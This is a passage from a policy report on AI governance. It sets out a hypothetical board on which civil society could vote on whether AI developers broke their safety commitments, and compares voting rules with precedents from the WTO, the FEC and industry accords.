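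But protection from investors does not prevent the founders' own mistakes. They too may want to release a model because a rival is about to, or because they believe only their company can be trusted to lead. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) stresses that nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders. The Trust is the exception because the founders do not elect its directors, so its membership and terms matter more after the listing.

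Companies can also argue that outsiders would slow urgent decisions and might leak dangerous details, such as how to get a model to help make a biological weapon. The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict some documents, but a weaker reason to exclude outsiders altogether, because the EU's Scientific Panel already has confidentiality rules and a small group of members who may see a company's evidence. A security breach may need a response within an hour, but a company usually has weeks to decide on its testing standards.

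The companies justify meeting one another by arguing that slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, while making other steps to pace development conditional on industry-wide action. The companies say competition law makes such coordination risky, and Austin thinks the accord works like a soft waiver of that law for their safety meetings. Competitors may sometimes need such permission to agree on safety rules, but it also removes one of the few legal limits on what they settle in private, so the absence of outsiders matters more.

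The administration prefers cooperation to regulation, according to the vice president's remarks at the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Austin replies that nobody elected the executives making these choices, and that any legitimate system must be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that people want someone other than the companies to set the rules, but not that they want campaign groups to do it. Many might be content with a government regulator.

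## How could an AI safety institution give civil society real power?

The board in this section would let an outside group vote on whether a developer has kept its safety promises, which no AI body described so far allows. It is a hypothetical design assembled for this report from parts of older bodies, and no government or company has proposed it.

The board has fifteen directors: six from AI companies, five from civil society, two from governments and two from universities. Each group elects its own directors. The board's only job is to decide whether a developer has broken a safety commitment. Suppose a developer promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, but then released one without running some of the tests. The developer argues that the model was a minor update that did not need them.

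### Three rules for one decision

Under a simple majority, finding a breach takes eight votes. Nine directors come from outside the industry, five from civil society and four from government and academia. The civil society directors therefore need three of those four to vote with them, and the companies can prevent the finding by winning over two.

This looks like the best rule for civil society, but companies that lose a vote may ignore it. In 2025, the Bangladeshi factory owners' association told its members to ignore a decision on worker complaints after brands and unions had outvoted the owners. That is one case, but developers on a voluntary AI board could also ignore votes they lose.

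Companies would probably want more protection before they joined. Under a double majority like the one in the Global Network Initiative's charter, a finding would need two-thirds of the board, or ten votes, including at least three companies, three civil society directors, one government and one academic, so that at least half of each constituency agreed. Four companies could then block any finding, as they can at the Global Network Initiative. Civil society would have the same veto, but it would seldom want to block a finding of breach, except perhaps to protect a small developer from unfair accusations by larger rivals.

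The Global Network Initiative has no known finding against a company, which is consistent with this analysis but doesn't prove it. The Forest Stewardship Council's 2017 ballots are stronger evidence, because four motions won two-thirds of the total vote and still failed when the economic chamber opposed them.

The last rule keeps the double majority but changes what the directors vote on. An independent assessor investigates first and issues a finding, which stands unless a double majority overturns it. If the assessor finds a breach, the companies need ten votes to overturn the finding, including three from civil society. Any three civil society directors can therefore protect the finding, even if the other twelve vote against it.

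| Directors who think the developer broke its promise | Simple majority | Double majority | Assessor found a breach | Assessor found no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine from outside the industry, and three companies | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| All nine from outside the industry, and no companies | Breach | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Three from civil society | No breach | No breach | Breach | No breach |
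| Two from civil society | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |

If every director voted by coin toss, a motion would win a double majority in 3,448 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, or 10.5%. A motion to find a breach would therefore fail 89.5% of the time, and the developer would avoid the finding. A motion to overturn a breach already found by the assessor would fail just as often, and the finding would stand. The voting rule is the same in both cases, but the default outcome when directors cannot agree is different, so a veto helps whoever prefers that default.

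### Default outcomes in trade and election law

When the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995, governments deliberately reversed the default for rulings on trade disputes. Under the earlier treaty system, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member agreed. According to *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse*, this allowed governments to block rulings against themselves. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it.

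Rubini (2021) notes that under the old default, governments adopted 80% of the panel reports even though the loser could object, because they valued the system and expected to win other cases. Developers on an AI board would have less reason for such restraint, because they could expect to be accused repeatedly while the civil society groups never would be.

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, shows the effect of a default more directly. According to Garrett's *Federal Election Commission* (2025), it has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and enforcement needs four votes. Three commissioners can therefore block a case. Ravel (2017), then a commissioner, calculated that deadlocks rose from 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 to 30% in those closed in 2016.

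For years these deadlocks ended in dismissal. *On the Voting Decisions of FEC Commissioners* (Weintraub, 2022) describes how commissioners who had lost the vote to pursue a complaint would usually then vote to dismiss it, so that the details became public and the complainant could challenge the dismissal in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not review a dismissal if the commissioners who blocked the case had cited prosecutorial discretion, which roughly means they thought it was not worth pursuing.

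Weintraub, a commissioner, then began voting against dismissal. Dismissal also needed four votes, so three commissioners could keep a case open. The law allows a complainant to sue the FEC if it has not acted within 120 days. If the court finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still does not act, usually within 30 days, the complainant can sue the accused directly. By October 2022, five complainants were doing so.

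The commissioners who favoured enforcement had three votes both before and after 2018, but those votes became more useful when a deadlock led to a lawsuit by the complainant instead of a dismissal. Weintraub was defending her own conduct, and her Republican colleagues said such cases were already over. The number of cases was also small, with one litigant complaining of seven wrongly held open, while the FEC had closed at least 594 in about four years. The legal dispute continued in February 2026, when CREW (2026), the watchdog group that had brought one of the five lawsuits, told a court that a deadlock is not a dismissal.

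Vacant seats matter for the same reason. In 2025, resignations and a disputed dismissal left the FEC with fewer than four commissioners, so it could not take enforcement action. Nearly a year later, Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported that stalled cases had risen from 154 to 307. On the AI board, vacancies would help the developer under a simple or double majority, because finding a breach would still take eight or ten votes. With an assessor, vacancies would help whichever side the assessor had agreed with.

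These cases support the idea that who benefits from a veto depends on the default, but they come from governments and a public agency. For a body that includes companies, the nearest precedents are the Bangladesh Accord, which had an independent inspector, and the Forest Stewardship Council, whose environmental chamber could protect a strict forest commitment for years. Nobody has yet tested an independent finding combined with a civil society veto over reversing it.

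### Who chooses the assessor?

The assessor's finding would be just as hard to overturn if it cleared the developer. Nine directors could believe that the developer broke its promise, as in the table's second row, and still fail to overturn the finding. Civil society would want something like the Accord's arbitration, which a union could start without winning a vote. In this design, any three directors could send a finding of no breach to an outside arbitrator, whose decision would be final. The Accord's two cases are encouraging because both brands paid, but they are limited evidence because both settled before a ruling.

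The rule also makes appointing the assessor the board's most important decision. If the appointment needed a double majority, four companies could leave the post empty, and there would be no findings to protect. Something similar happened at the WTO. Raghavan warned that the United States was blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, and that this could soon disable the whole dispute system. In December 2019 the court was left with too few judges to hear appeals, so the veto over appointments had much the same effect as the old veto over rulings.

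If the board has not agreed on an assessor within, say, 60 days, a court or an arbitration institution could make the appointment. This would be safer than letting the current assessor stay until a successor arrives, as FEC commissioners may do when their terms expire, because that would let four companies keep a lenient assessor for as long as they liked.

### Funding, exit and information

The companies would pay a fixed levy into a pool, and the board's staff would assign assessors to cases and pay them from that pool. This part of the design has the strongest evidence behind it. Auditors in the Gujarat pollution experiment reported far more honestly under a similar arrangement.

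In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They would use no industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would have companies pay for shared testing equipment instead.

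The civil society directors would also need money from elsewhere. Giving each of the five directors two full-time staff would cost $1.5 million a year, assuming $150,000 per person, which is slightly more than the Global Network Initiative's revenue in 2024. A pool of public and foundation money could pay for this. Suppose each director had a 20% chance of giving in to company pressure. If the five were independent, the chance that at least three would give in is about 6%. If they all relied on the same donor, it could be close to 20%. The evidence that funding affects what non-profits say is good but indirect, because it comes from their comments on American regulations.

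The academics' funding matters too. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, whose public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Under a simple majority, the companies could block a finding with the votes of two academics who have company grants. If the assessor's finding stands by default, the companies also need three civil society votes to overturn it.

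Companies would sign a fixed-term contract, as the Accord's brands did for five years. A company that resigned early would still have to pay the levy and would remain bound by the board's findings until the term ended. Courts could enforce the contract, and the Accord's settlements suggest that the threat of enforcement can make companies pay.

Civil society directors could leave at any time, and the board would still count their empty seats. If three of the five left, the other two would be less than half of the group, so the board could not overturn any finding until the seats were filled. The seven groups whose departures this report examined gained nothing by leaving because the bodies could carry on without them. Under this rule, the companies would have a reason to bring the group back. But nobody has tried it, and the Global Network Initiative does the opposite by sharing an empty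 seat's vote among the constituency's other directors.

The contract would guarantee the assessor access to models and test records. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The public would receive each finding within six weeks, the Accord's limit for inspection reports, and would see how each constituency voted. The Accord is moderately good evidence that publishing findings helps, because factories fixed most of the published hazards, although buyers' threats to end orders were probably a large part of the reason.

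Publishing findings would not show whether civil society had influenced the commitments. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that would link each contribution to the resulting change in an AI system and to a test that anyone could rerun on later versions. Mushkani reviewed documents from four urban planning projects and found that such links were often missing. The ledger is still a specification, with no results from use, but a similar log of who proposed each commitment and what became of the proposal would make the empty-seat test much easier to apply.

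### Objections

The most obvious objection is that nobody elected the NGOs, yet their three members could overrule twelve others, including the two who represent elected governments. But the three cannot write a commitment or accuse anyone of breaking it. They can only preserve an independent finding that a developer broke a promise it had made. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly gave public interest groups a part in enforcing laws but thought a single group too narrow a base for writing them. A right of appeal to a court would also ensure that the three did not have the last word.

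Even so, somebody has to decide which groups may vote for the five directors. A company could fund friendly non-profits and encourage them to register, so voting groups would need to follow strict rules on disclosing corporate money.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and his co-authors warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The models and dangerous details would therefore stay with the assessor's staff. The directors would see a written finding, and two directors with security clearance, one from civil society and one from a government, would check it against the evidence.

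In the skipped-tests example, the directors need to know which tests the developer left out, and they can learn this without any biological detail. In other cases, the sensitive details will be harder to separate from what the directors need to know, and most directors would then be voting on evidence they had not seen. The assessor, not the developer, should decide what to withhold, because developers have an interest in calling embarrassing facts dangerous.

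Making the assessor's finding the default is the fastest of the three rules, since the finding takes effect before the board meets. This partly answers another objection developers might raise, that a fifteen-member board is too slow for AI. A developer may still have to wait weeks for the board to overturn a mistake. The board could have 21 days to decide, as the Accord's committee had to settle a dispute, and the finding would stand if the board missed the deadline. That would fit within the pre-release review of up to 30 days that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed (Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*).

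Vetoes cause deadlock, as the FEC's record shows. When an assessor's finding is the default, it stands if the board deadlocks. The same vetoes would work less well for writing commitments, because a deadlocked board could be stuck with outdated ones. Hassabis expects tests to need updating perhaps every quarter, and the Forest Stewardship Council took more than a decade to replace its intact forest rule. Expiry dates would help, but if commitments lapsed unless the board renewed them, the companies could get rid of a strict one by not voting to renew it.

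The best-supported objection is that companies will choose a weaker forum. After Rana Plaza, Gap and Walmart created their own scheme rather than share control with unions. Even the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would probably leave Meta and many developers of open models out of its first assessments, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). A White House draft order on a public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules.

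A voluntary board with these voting rules would therefore attract few companies. The solution is to make a developer's access to a market depend on taking part. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points to the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards on money laundering are hard to ignore because financial markets may shut out those that fail them. Some companies might accept something similar. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) surveyed 32 private-sector actors, whose most common answer was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both themselves and the public. The sample is too small to represent the industry.

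Finally, civil society groups disagree about AI. Some worry most about losing control of advanced systems, and others about discrimination, surveillance or jobs. If two of the five civil society directors came from the first kind of group, two worked on civil rights and one came from a union, companies could offer the civil rights and union directors something they cared about more than biological testing. That could win the companies the three civil society votes they need to overturn a finding on it, though they would still have to persuade at least one government director and one academic. The disagreement should matter less in judging whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but it would matter a great deal in deciding what developers should promise. Seats for different concerns are still valuable because, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, the public would not trust a body that ignored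 jobs, privacy and inequality.

### Current proposals

Citizens' assemblies are one way to settle what the promises should cover. In an assembly, residents, usually chosen by lottery, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue, and in September it held workshops on a toolkit for running local assemblies.

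A lottery is a better answer than an NGO election to the complaint that nobody chose the participants, and people who serve once have no funder to please. But an assembly usually disbands after it reports, so it cannot notice a year later that a developer has broken a promise. It also needs another body to act on its advice. An assembly could choose what the commitments cover and leave the fifteen-member board to enforce them.

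The Center on International Cooperation proposes that UN processes define in advance why a company is taking part, what it must report in a form that others can check, and how it will answer for what it does. This could stop the largest companies from using their money to gain access, but it would not give anyone else a vote. Civil society groups are preparing for the same meetings, the Global Dialogue and the Geneva summit, through three working groups on AI policy that they share with governments, companies and academics. According to *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026), members will meet monthly as volunteers until June 2027 and send proposals to both. The groups that most need to be heard may be the least able to spare staff for nine months of unpaid work.

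Industry's own plans are the most advanced. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) quotes OpenAI confirming in September that the largest companies were working on a standards body. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight. 李 adds that the authority would certify auditors and clarify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, a role close to that of the fifteen-member board. The authority's enforcement powers and membership rules are still undecided.

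Outsiders may get prominent roles in the institution. Those being discussed as scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The advisers would serve as individuals, so no outside group would have the power to replace them.

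The board in Hassabis's version would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants independent members to hold the majority. His essay does not mention seats for civil society, but it does include the condition such a seat would most need: once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. If the board did nothing, the model would stay off the market, so a veto would favour caution.

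Critics disagree about how far government should control an AI safety institution. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. A Brookings piece proposes that companies and civil society jointly write standards for companies' conduct, while governments oversee the process and make the standards enforceable. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says the donations did not influence the piece.

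Van Geuns, a human rights lawyer, makes the proposal that would give civil society the most power. He wants laws to create public oversight boards with a veto over uses of AI, and to let affected groups demand the withdrawal of systems that entrench injustice. He leaves open who would sit on the boards and how they would vote. Members' power would also depend on what happens when a board reaches no decision. If a system needs the board's approval before anyone may use it, members who can block a decision can keep it out of use. Blocking decisions would not stop a system that is already running, so members would need the power to order it to stop.

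Mushkani proposes a smaller version of that power, called "Capability Vouchers", in which an organisation that uses an AI system would authorise community representatives to pause particular functions. A city that buys planning software, for example, could let residents' representatives pause a feature that misrepresented their neighbourhood. The city could write this into the purchase contract without waiting for a new law, though the pause would apply only to the city's own use of the software.
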